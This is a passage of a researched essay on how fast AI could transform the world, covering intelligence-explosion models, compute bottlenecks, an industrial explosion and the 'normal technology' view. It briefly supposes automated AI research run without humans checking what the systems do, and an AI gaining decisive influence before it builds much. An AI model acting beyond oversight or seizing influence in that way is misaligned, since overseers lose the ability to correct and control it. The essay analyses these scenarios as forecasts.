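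The paper describes all this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and gives the exact numbers little weight. It treats software's distance from its limits as the most uncertain input, with a range from a million-fold improvement to ten quadrillion-fold. The simulation is conservative in allowing no new chips, but less so in assuming that the company never stops to check what its AI systems are doing or to wait for a regulator.

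### From automated coding to superintelligence

Some parts of research are easier to automate than others, which a single number for research ability doesn't show. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the judgement to choose good experiments and learn the right lessons from them.

Their first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. They estimate when it will arrive by extending a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. After that, code is no longer scarce, but people still have to decide which experiments to run with limited computing power. In the second stage, AI takes over those decisions too. The stage ends when AI's judgement matches the best human researcher's and the company no longer needs people for research.

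In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help until it either becomes superintelligent or runs out of ways to improve. The forecasters call an AI superintelligent when, on virtually every mental task, it leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. Better coding helps less and less, since even perfect code has to wait for computer time. The fastest takeoffs happen when AI's judgement improves faster than good ideas become scarce, because better judgement alone then makes each doubling shorter than the last.

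In the median case, if judgement were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20 per cent longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in only 38 per cent of simulations. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent isn't directly comparable, because it covers every kind of software improvement, but the gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how a modeller divides up research. In the AI Futures Model, a growing supply of chips can also carry AI to superintelligence when better judgement alone can't.

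In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year at 30 per cent, and within three years at 60 per cent. The model's own figures were 26 and 43 per cent. He raised both partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. In the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, the same step took about a year, as Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, that scenario's lead author, trusts the newer model more on when takeoff will begin than on how fast it will be.

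### Whether one project could pull ahead

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called going "foom". Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster, but he did not believe that one small team could leave everyone else behind. In his view, capability comes mostly from having many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and any one team produces only a small share of them. It gets the rest by buying, copying and hiring, so rivals tend to advance together. Farming and industry each sped up growth enormously without putting one village or firm in charge of the world.

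Yudkowsky answered that no earlier inventor could redesign the mind that did the inventing. He also thought a few changes to a mind's basic design could matter more than a mass of accumulated knowledge, as they seem to have done between apes and humans. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains how this could lead to one dominant project. An AI that makes itself more intelligent also gets better at improving itself further, so its lead over rivals compounds.

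But a lead compounds only if the improvements stay inside the project. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* added that the project would have to become a better source of useful ideas for itself than the rest of the world put together, which seems hard to achieve. Even Kokotajlo, who expects events much like those in AI 2027, doubts that any company will have as large a lead as the fictional company in that scenario.

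Hanson's argument is weaker if progress becomes much faster than the spread of ideas. Suppose rivals need three months to copy or rediscover what the leader knows. At today's pace they would be three months behind, but if the leader has sped up tenfold, they would be behind by two and a half years of ordinary progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lists this widening gap among the dangers of automated research. The gap would narrow again if the rivals automated their own research soon afterwards. Hanson's objection therefore bears mostly on how many parties would have superintelligence, and has little bearing on how soon the first would have it.

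### Whether the growth could last

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind could continue for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that growth that keeps accelerating until machines far surpass us would be so unusual that we should want strong evidence before expecting it, and that Bostrom and others haven't supplied any. Ideas usually get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The parts of a process that are hard to speed up also limit how fast the whole process can go. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs.

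The chip figures are weaker evidence against a sudden leap than they seem, because r already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which makes r roughly 5. But chips are an exceptionally favourable case, and Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software.

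The chess example depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. There may be no fact about which scale is right.

Thorstad's doubt about sustained growth is harder to answer, and Forethought's forecast partly supports it, since r drops below 1 within three months in the median case. But a sudden leap may not require sustained growth. Aschenbrenner argues that a million-fold jump in research effort would produce a huge one-off gain even if returns were too poor to keep the process going. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings still take less than four and a half years.

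Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about the effect of six years of progress. It might turn 30,000 automated researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million that think at 120 times human speed. Each would also be much more capable, with a lead over the top expert about three times the top expert's lead over a median one. If that is even roughly right, a burst of progress that then died out could still reach superintelligence.

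### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord has a more mathematical objection. AI improvement comes in rounds, because someone must design, train and test a system before it can help build its successor, but most recent models, including Forethought's, treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term epidemiologists use for the interval between one infection and the next.

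A true singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, because a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year, however much each one improves the software. The number is still finite if the rounds get shorter but never take less than a second. Their lengths must therefore shrink towards zero, and quickly. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take two years in all, but rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on take for ever, because that sum has no upper limit.

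The size of the improvement in each round matters much less than how quickly the rounds shrink. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up without limit. Even very large improvements can't produce a singularity if the rounds shrink too slowly, but small and even dwindling improvements can if the rounds shrink fast enough. In the usual economic models, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But when rounds have a definite length, growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching a singularity. So if some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, that alone would not mean a singularity was coming.

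Hardly anyone expects infinite intelligence, so the result is mainly useful for directing attention to how short a round of improvement can get. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, and settle into a much faster exponential once they couldn't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times so that we can see which phase we are in.

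Developers could deliberately shorten the rounds. Aschenbrenner suggests that a company whose algorithms had become 100,000 times as efficient could use a factor of ten of that gain to finish a training run in days instead of months. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which training has to speed up along with everything else, which uses up some of the improvement, and their results barely changed. Alternatively, a company might do only a handful of large training runs in the year and save up its discoveries for each. Progress would be just as fast, but it would come in a few big jumps, and people would have little chance to learn from intermediate systems.

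Ord also questions what would explode, since the equations describe the efficiency of software. An AI with unlimited computing power might still do badly at work whose quality no program can check. Such a leap could therefore be very fast and still leave gaps, perhaps in the judgement that a court or council needs. He doesn't conclude that automated research would be safe. Even if it only made AI progress ten times as fast, without an explosion, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

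## The view that chips, experiments and factories will set the pace

Many people who expect AI to transform the world think the change will be continuous, because it depends on chips, experiments and factories that intelligence alone can't speed up. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known definition of a gradual takeoff in 2018. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

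Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, while doubling it in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year. Christiano reasoned that a crude version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, and that a crude AGI would already be very useful. He therefore expected powerful AI to speed up the economy for some years before something far more powerful arrived. He conceded that nuclear weapons had broken this pattern. Yudkowsky rejected this view and expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI abruptly took over. World output may also be a late indicator, since an AI could gain decisive influence before it had built much.

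### Experiments as a bottleneck

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new idea for training AI works, which takes time and a lot of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the time among the real-world bottlenecks that tests of automated researchers leave out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that, without new chips, automated researchers would have to share the existing computing power.

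Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on thinking and coding and ten on an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, and if AI does it instantly, ten. The whole project can therefore go at most ten times faster, however clever the AI is. In general, if a fraction f of the work can't be hurried and the rest goes s times faster, then

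overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

which can never exceed 1/f.

A tenfold limit on the speedup would still allow a decade of progress in a year, which is what Aschenbrenner predicts. That limit also holds only if the list of steps stays the same. Better researchers might do without the ten-day experiment, or replace it with one that takes an afternoon.

### Whether thinking can replace computing

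Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A farmer can weed a field with a tractor or with more people using hoes, so machines and labour are substitutes. Each bus needs one driver, so extra drivers are no use without extra buses, and the two are complements. For AI research, the elasticity σ is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

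A standard formula combines computing power K and research labour L into total research effort:

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here the two inputs start out equally important, and at σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows how research effort changes if computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour.

| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
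|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute soon yields almost no further progress, however many are added. An intelligence explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

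They tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each recording one company's staff numbers, wages, computing use and the price of computing in one year. They analysed these in two ways and got opposite answers.

One analysis counts raw computing power. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, is 2.58. If that estimate is right, automated researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

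The other counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept spending a growing share of their money on computing. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are no use without more computing power. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because they stretch the computing power for experiments and for the leading model equally, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same.

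The data can't settle which analysis is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That comes close to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate is fragile too, because pricing computing differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Both economists later worked with Cunningham on the paper that calls their findings inconclusive.

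Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki, calls the evidence mixed. A small trial may be a poor guide to a model thousands of times larger, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and could get better at it.

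### Fewer and smaller experiments

Those who expect a sudden leap reply that smarter researchers would need less computing power. They could predict some results without running experiments, stop hopeless experiments early, or learn as much from much smaller ones.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half the computing, a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

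At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so better judgement would do more for research than new chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation.

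The problems were unusually convenient, since each fitted on one chip and had a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this doesn't show that the models are worse than the experts. But a method that saves computing on familiar kinds of improvement may not save much on a new paradigm.

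*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, much faster chips for eight research projects. Its papers got no better, and their score from one automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Weak experimental design, rather than a lack of computing power, was holding the agent back. This is poor evidence about a future agent that designs experiments well, because computing power may become the bottleneck once design no longer is.

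Researchers who needed few experiments would still have to wait for the final training run, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much of that delay developers can avoid.

### Three feedback loops

If software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, more and better chips still might. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and make more chips.

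AI will probably take over software research first, partly because AI companies have all the data on how their own researchers work. Chip research is more varied, and specialists learn much of it through apprenticeship. Automating production requires capable robots, which have been slow to arrive. The effects of these feedback loops would accumulate, because software research would continue after AI had also taken over chip research.

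| Loops running | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months, to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12 |
| Software and chip technology | many months, to print new chips | about 75% | 10^18 |
| All three | years, to build chip factories | about 90% | 10^23 |

These chances leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, and Forethought calls all the numbers very rough. The last row assumes that industry uses only energy available on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

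An explosion that needs all three loops would start more slowly because factories take time to build. But it could go further, because factories can keep adding chips, while software can only get so much out of a fixed stock. The loop in which robot factories build more robot factories is also the most likely to speed up. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and better designs raise it further. As long as raw materials last, this loop doesn't depend on r having a favourable value.

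Forethought describes three ways this could go. In a gradual scenario, software and chip technology aren't enough, and progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 before factories make it very fast. In a bumpy scenario, software quickly improves a thousandfold, then stalls until industry catches up. In a rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories so much faster that progress doesn't noticeably pause.

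The industrial loops may take five to 20 years, while the software loop takes months, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The loops could also speed each other up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation still becomes infinite within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. AI companies already do something similar when they spend the revenue from better models on more chips.

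### The industrial explosion

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all its physical work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Without any improvement on 2017 production methods, physical output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An economy that could build robots to staff them could reinvest nearly all its output. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months.

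The first few years would be slower because there are hardly any suitable robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the build-up, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again. That is close to the sequence Christiano called slow, although Binder calls it an explosion.

Some tasks might prove impossible to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. But if the remaining work took years to learn, the shortage would come sooner.

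Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) begins with AI directing human workers. An AI watching through a worker's phone camera could give instructions minute by minute. Together with better-run firms and more manual workers, this might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over, with their numbers doubling in about a year at first. Their growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought bases that limit on animals such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and says it has less confidence in this research than in its other work.

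Epoch AI's growth modelling suggests that AI could make economic growth feed on itself. In standard growth theory, doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and the extra research that a bigger economy can fund raises it further. Unlike a human population, a workforce of AI systems can expand on demand. Epoch's researchers examined nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They still thought high confidence was unwarranted, because nobody knows how strongly governments would respond or how severe the physical bottlenecks would be.

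### Who would gain power

A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely an American company. If the explosion went far enough, that company could pull ahead of every other company and country without needing anything more from them.

An explosion that also needed better chips would give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chips or the equipment to produce them. One that needed new factories would spread power further, to countries with mines, energy and construction industries. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to do well because they can build quickly and have permissive rules. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power.

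The widening gap between leader and rivals that Ord warns of would also be far smaller in an industrial explosion. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months. If software doubled in efficiency every 11 days, as in Davidson and Houlden's forecast, a four-month lead would make the leader's software about 2,000 times as efficient as its rivals'. In an economy that doubled every year, the same lead would mean 26 per cent more output. A two-year lead would still matter, because it would mean four times the production. Binder points out that the leader could use that production to make weapons, and that a small country with automated factories might outgun a much larger one without them.

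An industrial explosion might not spread power widely. A company that had already been through a large software explosion might design factories that nobody else could match, and in Forethought's rapid scenario it would not have to wait long for them. If its software had stopped improving before that point, it would need other people's land, electricity and machinery, and the owners could set conditions.

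## The view that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did

Even a company with all the chips and factories it wanted would still need other people to put its AI to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect that to take decades, as they argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They mean that AI is a tool, will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully predict, and that people should treat it as one. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will determine its own future.

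### From invention to everyday use

A new AI method changes little until someone builds a product with it and others reorganise their work around that product. Narayanan and Kapoor take this idea from research on how earlier innovations spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, and he and Kapoor describe different obstacles at each.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | Main obstacles |
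|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Cost of computing, researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, safety testing, knowledge nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Habit, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms, changing laws |

Their main historical example is electricity. According to research by the economic historian Paul David, nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central generating station and a visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory typically ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who only swapped the engine for an electric motor gained little. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Workers then had more freedom to make decisions,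 so firms had to hire and train people differently, and each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

Electricity may not be the best guide to how quickly AI will change society. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls it a good comparison but gives equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s faded disappointingly early. An article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* (2025) notes that information technology raised productivity much faster than steam did in its early years, and concludes that society has become better at exploiting inventions. If so, 40 years is too long an estimate for AI, though a comparison of two technologies is weak evidence of a trend.

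Products can take decades too when mistakes have serious consequences. Driverless cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's self-play, by driving, collecting data and driving better. AlphaZero took a few hours, but driverless cars took more than 20 years because safety limited how much testing developers could add in each round. Some faults also appear only in real use. *When Decades Become Days* (2025) recounts that Waymo rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, where its cars became notorious for honking at one another in the night.

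Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that test scores show how useful an AI system is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. It is easy to test how well AI sorts legal requests by subject, because each request has a right answer. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but AI's skill at this is harder to test because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

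By 2026, proponents of this view had an example in software engineering. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan tells Mounk that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides intellectual work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it, maintaining it and answering for it. If each takes about a third of the time, an AI that does the middle part instantly makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. In practice, Narayanan says, the other two parts have grown to fill the time saved.

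### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual argument about superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. We differ little biologically from our distant ancestors, but we can alter the planet's climate because we have more knowledge and better tools. AI is another such tool and makes the people who use it more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that its power must increase too, since people can limit what an AI controls.

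They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception, because fast calculation matters so much that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends. But they think few important tasks are like chess. When work needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people stay in charge of the rest.

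Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance sets a limit on some tasks and that people have nearly reached it. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, replied that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think we are near the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never thought biology fixed human ability. They argue that people can improve their forecasts with better polls, better training and AI.

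Much of this dispute is about which humans to compare AI with. Genewein and colleagues compare it with human experts who have only the technology of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with humans who can use the latest AI, and conclude that AI won't generally exceed them. The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether people still have a role, but only where people improve on what the AI would do alone. In chess they don't, and it is unclear how many other activities will become like chess in this respect.

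### What the view predicts

Some readers took the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as support for the essay, but its authors objected. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. They say the same of recursive self-improvement, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI. For example, an AI that had redesigned itself would still need a licence to prescribe drugs. In a footnote they concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement.

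Slow adoption also applies only to useful work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that an attacker doesn't need to retrain a workforce or reorganise a firm before causing harm. They propose countering misuse by strengthening society's defences, and they don't claim that slow adoption will give people time to do it.

This view is hard to test with benchmarks because it is compatible with any rate of technical progress. If an AI proved a famous conjecture, that would count against the view only if an AI with that much ability could also get past the obstacles. But two of the claims that support the view are easier to check. One is that AI's abilities are uneven, so most jobs will still need people. The other is that people take a long time to make use of an ability once AI has it.

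### How uneven AI's abilities are

The broadest test of AI on paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

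A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly does well on exam questions. But the index includes only work that can be delivered as a computer file, so it leaves out jobs such as nursing and plumbing. Half the projects took the freelancer less than about 12 hours, so the index is a poor guide to work lasting months. Every project also begins with a brief, in which a client has already decided what needs to be done. And because an agent fails on nearly six projects in ten, somebody has to check its work to find the failures.

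Most evidence about longer projects comes from companies' demonstrations. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in their newsletter that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing programs. They still counted the project as growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The eight-day project that Anthropic described in November adds to that evidence.

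AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't. Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions that are easy for humans and cover 20 basic abilities. One task, given as an example in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026), is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report that the five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 per cent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text in images and tracking moving things, finds the same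 weakness.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in general, because its makers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. It also does not measure how models perform on difficult work. But small error rates matter in long jobs. If a job had 50 easy steps and an AI got each one right 97 per cent of the time, it would finish without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time, assuming the errors were independent and the AI never caught any. An AI that checks its work would do better. Google also reports significant progress on the exam within six months.

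Medical diagnosis requires judgement as well as knowledge. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

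That is a large lead on a central task of a skilled profession. But nobody in the study had to physically examine a patient or answer for a missed cancer, and a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the AI should be compared with a doctor who can use it. If doctors who often overruled the AI did worse than the AI alone, diagnosis would have become like chess, where people who overrule the computer usually make its play worse.

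Mathematics may already have changed faster than this view predicts. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI in 2026 proved a result about when the equations of fluid flow break down, settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) adds the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm in the company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input.

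These proofs show that AI can answer questions mathematicians had already posed precisely. The futurist Ramez Naam, in a 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, calls this ability narrow superintelligence and expects more of it wherever a computer can check the answers. He doesn't think superhuman mathematics implies superhuman judgement elsewhere, and he finds a wide gap between benchmark scores and AI's success on OpenAI's own research tasks.

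The unevenness might not last. Eli Lifland has argued that large coding projects require general judgement, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that models that learn this judgement from coding will be able to use it in other jobs. *When Decades Become Days* is less sure. In 2025 AI still couldn't do a radiologist's job, although it had long surpassed the average radiologist at many kinds of image analysis. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, and sees no reason why it wouldn't. A company could pay to record people doing any task that remains and train the next model on the recordings.

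The Remote Labor Index gives Lifland some support, because many of its projects involve design or media rather than programming. But developers may have trained their models directly on such work, and the results don't show how much of the improvement carried over from training on other kinds of work.

### How far people use it

More than a billion people use AI, and by one measure it has spread faster than the personal computer. About 40 per cent of American adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent within three years for PCs. But PCs were expensive, whereas a chatbot can be free, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. They suspect that AI has spread more slowly than PCs on a fairer measure.

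On this view, making a tool available is only the first step in its spread. Nearly a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors report using AI, but many of those uses are routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024 only about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. These figures predate the strongest models. More recently, over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half, though that figure doesn't show how much work they gave it (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

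Profits have lagged behind use. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that in a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37 per cent of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries said AI contributed to their organisation's operating profit. The column attributes this lag to firms adding AI without redesigning how they work. Factories did the same when they first adopted electricity.

The evidence on employment is less clear. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is a possible cause, according to the report.

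AI probably didn't start the decline, since few firms had reorganised around chatbots by April 2023. It could explain more of what followed, especially if firms stopped hiring juniors for work that AI could do. In that case AI would have affected employment within four years of ChatGPT's launch, far sooner than electricity raised measured productivity. Slow change could still be painful. The IMF's magazine cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the first decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose.

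Some institutions have chosen to restrict AI, including the two largest school districts in the United States. In September 2026 New York City barred elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of every age, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* A more capable model wouldn't necessarily persuade the districts to lift these restrictions, and might strengthen the worry that AI would do the children's work for them.

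### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

Electricity needed wires, motors and eventually new buildings, but an AI agent can reach a firm through the internet connection it already has. Unlike earlier technologies, the agent could also do much of the work of adoption, such as studying how an office runs, proposing a better arrangement and training the staff. A new firm wouldn't need to reorganise at all. Mounk asks Narayanan why companies designed around AI from the start wouldn't replace more of the human judgement that existing companies depend on. If AI can manage other AIs, as theahura expects, such a company might need very few people.

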